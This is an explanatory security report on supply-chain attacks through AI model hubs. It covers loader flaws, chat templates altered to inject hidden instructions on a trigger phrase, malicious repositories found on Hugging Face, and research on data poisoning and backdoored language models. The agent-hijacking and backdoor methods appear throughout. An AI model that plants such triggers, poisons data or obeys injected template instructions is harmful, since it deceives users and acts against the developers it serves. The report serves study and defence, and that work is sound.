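Hugging Face's Diffusers, a library for image-generation models, had three related flaws. *Facehugger Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers Open Door to Supply Chain Attacks*, by Zafran, the company that discovered them, traces all three to the way the library fetched a model in two separate requests but checked for custom code only after the first. If the second result differed from the first, custom code could get past the check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom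 Code Safeguard* reports that one of the three relied on a quirk in how the library formatted a piece of text, so the attacker may not have needed to change the repository between the two requests. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) records another, which affected versions before 0.38.0. The library checked for custom code in the function that downloads models, when it should have checked at the point where the code loads, so any route that skipped the download also skipped the check.

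Current versions of both libraries protect users from the bugs above. But Zafran blames these bugs on people treating everything in a model repository as passive data, although configuration files and loading scripts can lead to running code, and that habit will probably produce more of them. Before version 2.11, PyTorch's own function for loading models that come with code showed a warning and carried on. NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0* notes that the user must now confirm before the function runs code from a repository that isn't on their trusted list.

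### Hidden instructions and altered tokenizers

A repository can also do harm without running forbidden code, by changing the text the model receives or the user sees. For example, if someone changes which number the tokenizer gives to each token, the same weights can produce different words. The tokenizer's vocabulary is plain data, so a search for malicious code would not detect the change.

Researchers have studied chat templates more. Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They altered the templates to add hidden instructions only when a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the phrase.

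The models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average with the original template and no phrase. Neither the phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone, but together they cut accuracy to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, such as a date a few years off, so a user who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to doubt them. In a second test, hidden instructions made the models include a web address chosen by the researchers in about 90% of their answers when the address was visible, and in 81% when it was hidden in the formatting. The models never included the address when the phrase was absent.

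Models that are better at following instructions seem to be more vulnerable. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack was 19.2% for the smallest and 0.2% for the largest, even though the largest did much better without the attack. One exception is Qwen3-4B, which still got 67.6% right under attack, far more than any other model. Fogel and colleagues report a correlation and don't claim to have shown the cause.

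The attack also worked on four inference engines, although only three of the eighteen models were tested on all four. Success rates differed between engines by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, since every engine runs the template and passes the result to the model.

The attack is more dangerous when the model is an agent that can take actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and email, the hidden instructions achieved the attacker's goal in 69% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger phrase, the rate was never above 0.8%. Qwen3-8B often ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted, so its low rate doesn't show that it resists the attack. In a smaller demonstration, a shopping agent sent made-up payment details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase as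 normal.

Defences against malicious instructions in emails and web pages didn't help much, because they inspect or mark outside content and the template's instructions aren't part of that content. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered models that the researchers uploaded and then removed. The scanners checked for malware and unsafe pickle commands, and the templates contained neither. Fogel and colleagues had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, but that it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

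LM Studio's answer puts a heavy burden on users, but they can at least check a template, because it is readable text. They can extract it from a GGUF file and compare it with the one the original developer published. Many differences will be legitimate, because companies often add their own instructions or safety rules. Hugging Face is in a better position to check. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates across those 1.8 million GGUF files, so most files must share a template with many others, and Hugging Face could start by reviewing the rare ones.

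### "The file is safetensors, so the model is safe"

This argument has four premises, and they fail in different places.

Safetensors protects the user only if the software loads the safetensors file. In a repository with several formats, that depends on the software. According to EleutherAI's post, Transformers loads safetensors by default when both are available, but an old script may name the pickle file directly. The user can check which file is loaded, and can delete the pickle file to be certain.

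The argument also assumes, correctly, that loading a safetensors file doesn't run code. The header has no field for a function, and the data section holds only numbers. A bug in a particular reader could still cause trouble, and the 2023 audit examined only one version of one reader. Even so, loading safetensors is much safer than using a pickle loader with a list of permitted functions.

Besides the weights file, the software that loads a model reads a configuration, a tokenizer and usually a chat template, and it may run custom code. The Transformers and Diffusers flaws and the altered templates all worked through these other files. Keeping libraries up to date, leaving trust_remote_code at false and comparing the template with the original deals with most of this risk, which the format of the weights does not reduce.

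Weights that run no code can still be harmful. A safetensors file preserves every number exactly, so a backdoor in a pickle model still works after the model is converted. The format's checks cover the position and size of each tensor, but not its values. The auditors pointed out that the library accepted weights that were infinite or not valid numbers, and Hugging Face responded by documenting this behavior. No format could do much more to stop backdoors, because the weights that contribute to them are ordinary numbers.

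Suppose that Q, the quantized copy in the example chain, is a GGUF file. Loading it doesn't use pickle, so the owner's computer is probably safe if the engine is up to date. But the account that published Q could have changed the template. The owner can best check for this by comparing Q's template with B's, because B's developer knows what format the model learned. If the base_model field names M, the owner can also compare Q's template with M's, but a match would show only that Q's publisher didn't change it. M's publisher could have altered it earlier.

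None of this would reveal the effect of the poisoned dataset. If the backdoor from D survived the merge and the quantization, it is now in Q's weights, and Q would still pass every format check, as it would if it were a safetensors file.

The format of Q also doesn't show what happened on other people's computers. M's publisher had to load F to merge it. If F was a pickle file containing malicious code, the code could have run on the publisher's machine, where it might have been able to change M before its release or take over the publisher's hub account. M could still be a valid safetensors file, and Q a valid GGUF, with no sign in either that a pickle file was involved.

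## Malicious repositories found on public hubs

Attackers have tried most of these routes on Hugging Face: pickle files, custom code, chat templates, and scripts that users run by hand. The documented cases go back to 2024. Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and their headline numbers need to be interpreted with some care.

### Pickle files, 2024 to 2026

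In March 2024 The Hacker News reported that JFrog, a software security company, had found as many as 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including some that ran code when a user loaded a pickle file. One gave an outsider control of the victim's machine through a connection to an address on a Korean research network. The outsider could have been a criminal using someone else's computer or a researcher testing whether the attack worked. The article's headline gives the count as "over 100", while *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes around 100 models that JFrog had flagged as worrisome.

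In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickle files. Hugging Face's scanners had not marked either as unsafe. The model the researchers examined looked like a proof of concept, so its author may not have intended to attack anyone.

*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository from May 2026 whose files had the usual names for LoRA adapter weights. Loading them in a controlled test started a program that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

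### A fake OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI published Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter was among the most popular on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository's publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation, but had added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker.

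The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes someone almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Nobody knows how many real people ran the script, but the false popularity helped the attacker by putting the fake repository at the top of a list that real users read.

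HiddenLayer reported the repository, and Hugging Face removed it. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a publisher called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. Five of the six had names that imitated those of derived models, including a quantized copy of a merge and a Qwen model distilled from Anthropic's Claude. Such names are so common on the hub that a user would have no particular reason to be suspicious.

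### Fake Qwen2 models

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a small fake Qwen2 model uploaded on 27 March 2026. A researcher found and reported it on 30 March, and Hugging Face then took it down. A reverse shell is a program that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

Pluto Security, the company that had found the Transformers configuration flaw, uncovered a much larger campaign that autumn. It began in September and involved 31 repositories under seven accounts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker presented the repositories as small Qwen2 models for testing, apparently to attract people who run models on their own GPU servers. If the user had set trust_remote_code to true, Python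 code in the repository installed a cryptocurrency miner and, in some versions, also opened a reverse shell.

The most downloaded of these repositories contained no model, yet it had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not recognise what the Python code would do.

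Pluto Security found the first group of repositories because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

This is one of the few cases with any evidence of what happened on victims' machines. Pluto Security traced about $5,000 in cryptocurrency to the attacker's main wallet. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. These figures are small next to 32,000 downloads, which suggests that most downloads didn't lead to much mining, but they don't show whether the attacker took passwords or keys through a reverse shell.

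### An AI agent that robbed itself

On 24 November 2026, a new account published a supposed Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds later, the program ran on the machine that had uploaded it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but the person directing it remains unidentified.

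The fake could attack through custom code, two pickle files or a chat template. Recent versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template by default, and the custom code runs only if the user permits it. Five hours later, the same account published a fake Mistral model with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. Its code searched for settings that appeared to belong to one particular platform for running models, so the agent's operator may have had a specific target.

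Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two posed as usable models, while nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

### Malspark's scan of the whole hub

Two days later, the researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a security project called Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with a combined 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Despite its title, the article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the models could have reached at most 2,428 users by then.

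An account called Mir2k published two of the five. The more popular was Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF, with 1,488 downloads according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The name describes an ordinary quantized copy of Huihui's version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. "Abliterated" means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Such models have a large audience, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 on the hub in July with that tag or a similar one. The original developers rarely publish these versions, so people who want one are used to downloading it from a stranger.

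Mir2k's other model had 458 downloads. The account was new, and on 22 November it had also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models that did not yet exist. Presumably the plan was to fill them when the models came out and people went looking for quantized copies.

Both Mir2k files contained a Windows program after the last tensor. GGUF software doesn't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. (A safetensors reader would have rejected the extra bytes.) The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. But it couldn't start itself, and at first nothing else in the repository started it.

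The chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November. On the 26th, Mir2k replaced both templates, twice. The new templates made the model begin every answer with a command, and a user who ran it would extract and start the hidden program. Someone could therefore have inspected the template on the 24th, found nothing wrong, and received a different one by downloading the model under the same name two days later. Requesting the earlier commit hash would have avoided the new template, though not the hidden program. Because the templates changed after upload, some of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads contained the program without the instruction that made it dangerous.

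The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 482 downloads between them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) notes that timdedid aimed them at people who work in security. This attack targeted the user's AI agent. When a message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. The attack could succeed only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

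Fogel and colleagues had tested this attack in the laboratory before it appeared in public repositories. Another company, Pillar Security, had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Criminals were caught using the idea about sixteen months later, though they may have adopted it earlier. Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining a poisoned template with a program at the end of the model file.

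All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November. Hugging Face then disabled them for breaking its content policy. Faisal cites a check on 28 November that put the total at 2,807 downloads, 379 more than the day before. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked again on 29 November and found all five disabled, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where the page showed 173 downloads. Its hash matched a malicious file in Malspark's analysis. Disabling a repository also doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

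### How common are malicious repositories?

The usual figure for the size of the problem comes from Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that Protect AI had scanned more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. The hub held about 2.7 million models that April, so the four million probably includes multiple versions of some models. An issue is something a scanner flags, and one model can have many.

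*DITTO*, the study of pickle scanning, gives a narrower figure that covers only files Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. The narrowest category is models that somebody has examined and found to be malicious. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated web page about another scan of GGUF templates, lists 24 such models.

| Scan | What it counted | Found | Examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Models with an unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | Over 4 million | About 1 in 80 |
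| *DITTO* | Pickle files with the hub's "unsafe" label | 21 | 8,859 | About 1 in 420 |
| *Canary* | Malicious templates in GGUF models | 24 | 185,000 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Malspark, GGUF repositories only | Confirmed malicious models | 5 | 226,310 | About 1 in 45,000 |
| Malspark, all repositories | Confirmed malicious models | 5 | 3,273,389 | About 1 in 655,000 |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 8,000, mostly because they measure different things. Protect AI's scanner flags files that could do something dangerous, and legitimate files often can. The Next Web also reports that JFrog's scanner removed 96% of the false positives in the hub's malware detection, which implies there were many. The 1-in-80 rate is best read as the share of models that deserve a second look, and doesn't support describing repositories as "full of malware".

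Malspark's rate is surely too low as an estimate for all kinds of malicious model. Its tool checks chat templates and looks for hidden data in GGUF files, so it would miss pickle attacks and custom code like that in the fake Qwen2 models. *Canary* found nearly six times as many malicious templates per GGUF model, but it also counts templates that suppress content or change answers, and its figure deserves little weight because the page is anonymous.

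Adding up the 2026 cases described above gives another rough estimate of 47 repositories that posed as models or adapters, or about 1 for every 70,000 on the hub in November. This is a minimum because it includes only what researchers found and published.

The definition of a malicious repository can change the total count far more than any improvement in scanning. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on pages that promise video game cheats and lead visitors to an infostealer. These pages advertise malware, and a developer looking for a language model would never load one. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious package for JavaScript programmers, whose victims needn't have heard of Hugging Face. Its operator distributed malware from Hugging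 Face and kept stolen data in private datasets there.

A single attacker can also account for most of the malicious entries on a smaller site. The Next Web cites an audit of ClawHub, a registry of add-on skills for AI agents, that found 341 malicious entries among 2,857, or 12%. One operation was responsible for 335 of them.

These rates don't measure the chance that a given download is malicious, because people don't pick repositories at random and most downloads go to a small number of well-known ones. The risk is much lower than the 1-in-70,000 figure suggests for someone who always gets models from the original developer, and higher for someone who searches for an uncensored GGUF copy of last week's release. Mir2k's main model had 1,488 downloads within five days, far more than most repositories ever get. If those downloads came mostly from people, a malicious model can reach many victims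 quickly even though such models are rare.

### Impersonation

Nearly all the attackers from 2026 copied an existing name. This is easy on a hub because a repository's full name consists of an account name and a model name, and only the account name is reserved. OpenAI controls what appears under "openai", but any other account can publish a model called "privacy-filter". Most reuse of names is honest. For example, accounts other than Qwen's publish nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen models, presumably with Qwen in the name because the files contain Qwen models. A scanner that flagged every unofficial repository with a famous model's name would therefore also flag almost all the useful ones.

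The name of a derived model makes an especially good disguise. A careful user would compare a copy of OpenAI's release with the original and notice that the account is wrong, but a quantized copy of somebody's abliterated version of Qwen has no obvious official page to compare it with. Cornelißen advises people to check how long the account has been active and whether anyone can trace how the file was made, and not to rely on download counts or likes. The privacy-filter case is a good reason not to rely on those numbers.

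None of the reports describes an attacker altering an established developer's repository, which would have reached many more people. An intruder got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Did any of these attacks pass to derived models?

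None of the reports mentions a model fine-tuned or merged from one of the malicious ones. Several of the fakes contained no weights, so they could not be fine-tuned or merged. Mir2k's and timdedid's GGUF files could run as models, but developers seldom build on quantized copies, and these were online for only about a week. A developer could also have spread part of the attack by copying one of the poisoned templates into a new repository, but nobody has reported this.

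The files themselves did spread. The fake Qwen2 model reappeared under another account, and a timdedid model was on Ollama as well as Hugging Face. A fingerprint such as the file's hash is enough to find exact copies like the one on Ollama, but it would not find a fine-tune of the same model, because training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

The reports don't describe a backdoor in any model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because these scans couldn't have detected one. Hugging Face's scanners search for known malware and dangerous commands, whereas a backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers. According to Faisal, Malspark's scan covered repositories with 2.56 petabytes of GGUF weights. Reading all of that in one day would require about 30 gigabytes a second, so the scan presumably read only the small parts it needed. Even a full read would not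 have revealed a backdoor, because the tool doesn't test how the weights affect a model's behavior. The tool can also rebuild a clean copy of an infected file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

In terms of probability, let H be the claim that some models on the hub have backdoors in their weights, and let E be the fact that the scans reported none. Bayes' rule gives

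odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A scan that cannot detect such a backdoor finds none whether or not one exists, so a clean result does not change the odds that one is there. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of one before Malspark's scan should still think so after it.

A better reason to expect few backdoors is that the known attackers had quicker ways to make money. An infostealer can collect passwords within minutes of reaching a machine. A backdoor takes training, and the attacker profits only if somebody deploys the model where the attacker can supply the trigger and exploit the result. A thief who wants cryptocurrency wallets would gain little from that work.

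That argument is weaker for an attacker who wants lasting influence over one company's or government's systems. Such an attacker could wait, and would have good reason to publish a model that works well and contains no malware. Some of the attackers in the known cases were also very careless. One left backup files in a test account, and another let an AI agent publish its own keys. Attackers who make such mistakes are more likely to be caught, so their methods are a poor guide to what a more careful attacker would do.

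## Poisoned datasets and backdoors in weights

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights before anyone downloads the model, either through the training data or by changing the weights directly. To poison the data, the attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. Training fits the weights to all the examples, and the ordinary ones do little to weaken this pairing because they don't contain the trigger. An attacker who controls the weights can train the model further on their own examples or edit the weights, without access to anyone else's data.

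Ordinary tests miss backdoors in language models, as they missed the one in BadNets, because the test inputs don't contain the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch with and without poisoned data. Their 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks when trained with the poisoned data and 58.3% when trained without it. After further training turned the poisoned models into agents, the hidden behaviour never appeared on a separate set of 300 ordinary tasks.

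### Poisoning data from the web

Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. For years, researchers studied what poisoned data would do to a model and mostly assumed that an attacker could get it into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be too expensive or legally risky. Each user downloads the images, perhaps years after the maintainer made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its addresses return. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten such datasets and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M.

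For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical", researchers bought some of the expired domains that had hosted images in public datasets, to find out whether people were still downloading those datasets. Their server returned an error instead of images, and over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had targeted 60% of the time.

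Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. Wikipedia made these snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to be captured before anyone undid it. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of past edits, without making any of their own, and estimated that an attacker could have got malicious text into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They expected account bans and limits on editing to keep the real share lower.

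The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include a hash of each image. The most popular download program now has an option to check the hashes and discard images that don't match. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with snapshots, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia changed how it makes them. The paper recommends randomising the order of the articles, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it.

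Hash checks can reject harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, probably almost all of them harmless. That may be why three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Hash checks also can't detect an image that was already poisoned when the maintainer made the list.

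### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attackers need roughly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training dataset is, at least for the behaviours they tested. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controlled. This made larger models look safer because they train on more data, and 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could produce. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

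The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

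The hidden behaviour was harmless. The models were supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size.

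The poisoned share of the data is

share = (poisoned documents × tokens per document) / total training tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

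The extra clean text didn't dilute the poison, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues note, and this makes up for seeing the poison less often. Clean text also doesn't contain the trigger, so the model rarely sees anything that contradicts what it learned, which probably helps the attacker. In a second experiment, the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone.

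The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, this time with a harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service gave similar results.

The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, so the study doesn't show that 250 web pages can corrupt any chatbot. They state that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. Anthropic adds in its summary that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. The company thinks the result is of limited use to attackers because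 their main difficulty is getting their text into a developer's training data at all.

### What the 2026 experiments added

Hu and colleagues addressed two of those open questions by testing a more harmful behaviour and giving the models a full course of later training. They poisoned the general training data of Qwen3-type models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

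With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely in all five models tested. With 2,500, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of test prompts. With about 500,000, or 0.1% of the training data, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that might occur in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant.

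In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the 92.7% falls to 50.9%. The runs with less poison are harder to interpret because each used only one random seed. For example, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 0.8% in a model with 4 billion parameters and 20.8% in a smaller one that had trained on less text. The experiment shows that 250 documents is not a general threshold, but it doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for this behaviour.

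The attacker also has to get the documents into the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public crawl of the web. They then put simulated comments through the software that one open project uses to prepare its data. The comments survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the quality filters. The overall chance for a page is

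0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 1 in 750. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated software could manage. To place the 500,000 documents of the most successful attack on agents, they would have to try nearly 400 million. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser, and nobody posted real comments to check the estimate.

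Graf and colleagues also tested the effect of such comments, using text that favoured one of two rival companies. At 0.1% of the training data, the poison raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean instruction tuning, the difference from an unpoisoned model was under 3 percentage points. A 65-million-parameter model kept more of the effect, 7.4 points out of 18.6. Later training therefore removed more of the effect from larger models, the opposite of the result in the experiment with agents. The two results are hard to compare because Graf and colleagues measured a mild preference, while the agent experiment measured a specific action after a trigger. Neither study trained a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so it isn't clear which trend would apply to the largest models.

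An attacker can more easily poison a model through a fine-tuning dataset on a hub, because whoever publishes the dataset controls all of it. *SilentCall* (2026) suggests how many poisoned examples such a dataset would need. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor meant to make the model call software tools secretly. The poisoned share of the data had no consistent effect on whether the backdoor worked. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

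If a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, the poison is harder to find in a larger dataset. A thousand poisoned examples make up 10% of a dataset of 10,000, so someone who read 100 examples at random would expect to see about ten of them. In a dataset of a million they make up 0.1%, and the same reader would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. The person who made F in the example chain could have checked D carefully and still missed the poisoned examples.

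Poisoned data can look harmless even to someone who reads it closely. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers that carried a preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, without mentioning it. The models picked up the preference. None of the eleven defences applied to the data reliably prevented this, even when another model paraphrased every answer. Tests of the fine-tuned models sometimes detected a problem, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a password.

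In this experiment, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect, at least in small models, and that this can happen naturally. Perhaps a specific response to a trigger depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and a general preference on their share, but there are too few experiments to establish a rule. Developers can't assume that mixing a doubtful dataset with plenty of good data makes it safe.

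### PoisonGPT

An attacker who publishes their own model has more freedom than one who poisons another developer's data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that attackers usually poison only a small share of the data so that the developer won't notice. An attacker who is also the developer can poison all of it, and can also edit the weights without further training.

The best-known demonstration of a direct edit is Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* (2023). Their company, Mithril Security, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon and otherwise answered normally. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

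The upload showed that an altered model could appear on the hub under a lookalike name, and that a benchmark could miss the change. The altered and original models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, but ToxiGen tests for toxic language and was unlikely to reveal a factual error about the moon landing. Even a test on the right subject can detect a real backdoor only if it includes a prompt that triggers it, and only the attacker knows which prompts do.

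PoisonGPT didn't show that its disguise would fool anyone. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository for deceptive content. The page had a notice that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it didn't mention the false fact. Mithril's chief executive thought the people who downloaded the model already knew about the change and were unlikely to have used it in a product.

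Mithril was also promoting a service for proving where models come from. Hugging Face called the company's framing an advertisement, but agreed that existing ways of examining models could miss important parts of their behaviour. The editing method may be less of a threat now. Li and colleagues tested weight-editing attacks under uniform conditions and found that attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open ones. An attacker today would probably fine-tune a backdoor into the model instead.

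### Has anyone attacked real users this way?

The poisoned models and datasets in these studies were all demonstrations. Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks on image datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images from those originally listed. They found one such domain in the 2018 dataset. Its new owner was a speculator whose server answered every image request with an advertisement, so a fresh download would have included adverts with the wrong captions. This is best classed as an accident, since the speculator presumably wanted to sell the domain and had no interest in AI models.

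The researchers found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M and wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. However, they examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with at least one changed image, including the 700 with the most changes, and they looked for only one method of attack.

None of these studies documents a backdoor in weights or a poisoned dataset that someone released to harm real users. Security companies have reported malicious models on hubs, but those models relied on other methods.

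Such attacks may really be rare. Poisoning a developer's general training data is difficult, and in the experiment with agents a harmful backdoor needed far more than 250 documents to work reliably. But anyone can publish a dataset with a thousand poisoned examples, or a fine-tuned model with a backdoor, on a hub, so difficulty is a poor explanation for the lack of known cases there. If nobody has done it, the likely reason is that few people have wanted to, perhaps because ordinary malware pays sooner.

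The other possibility is that attacks have happened and nobody has noticed. People who lose their passwords or cryptocurrency have a reason to look for malware, but someone who gets a bad answer from a language model will probably assume it's an ordinary mistake. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle whether a model has a backdoor either. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner tested on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It identified four of the five, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none of the models.

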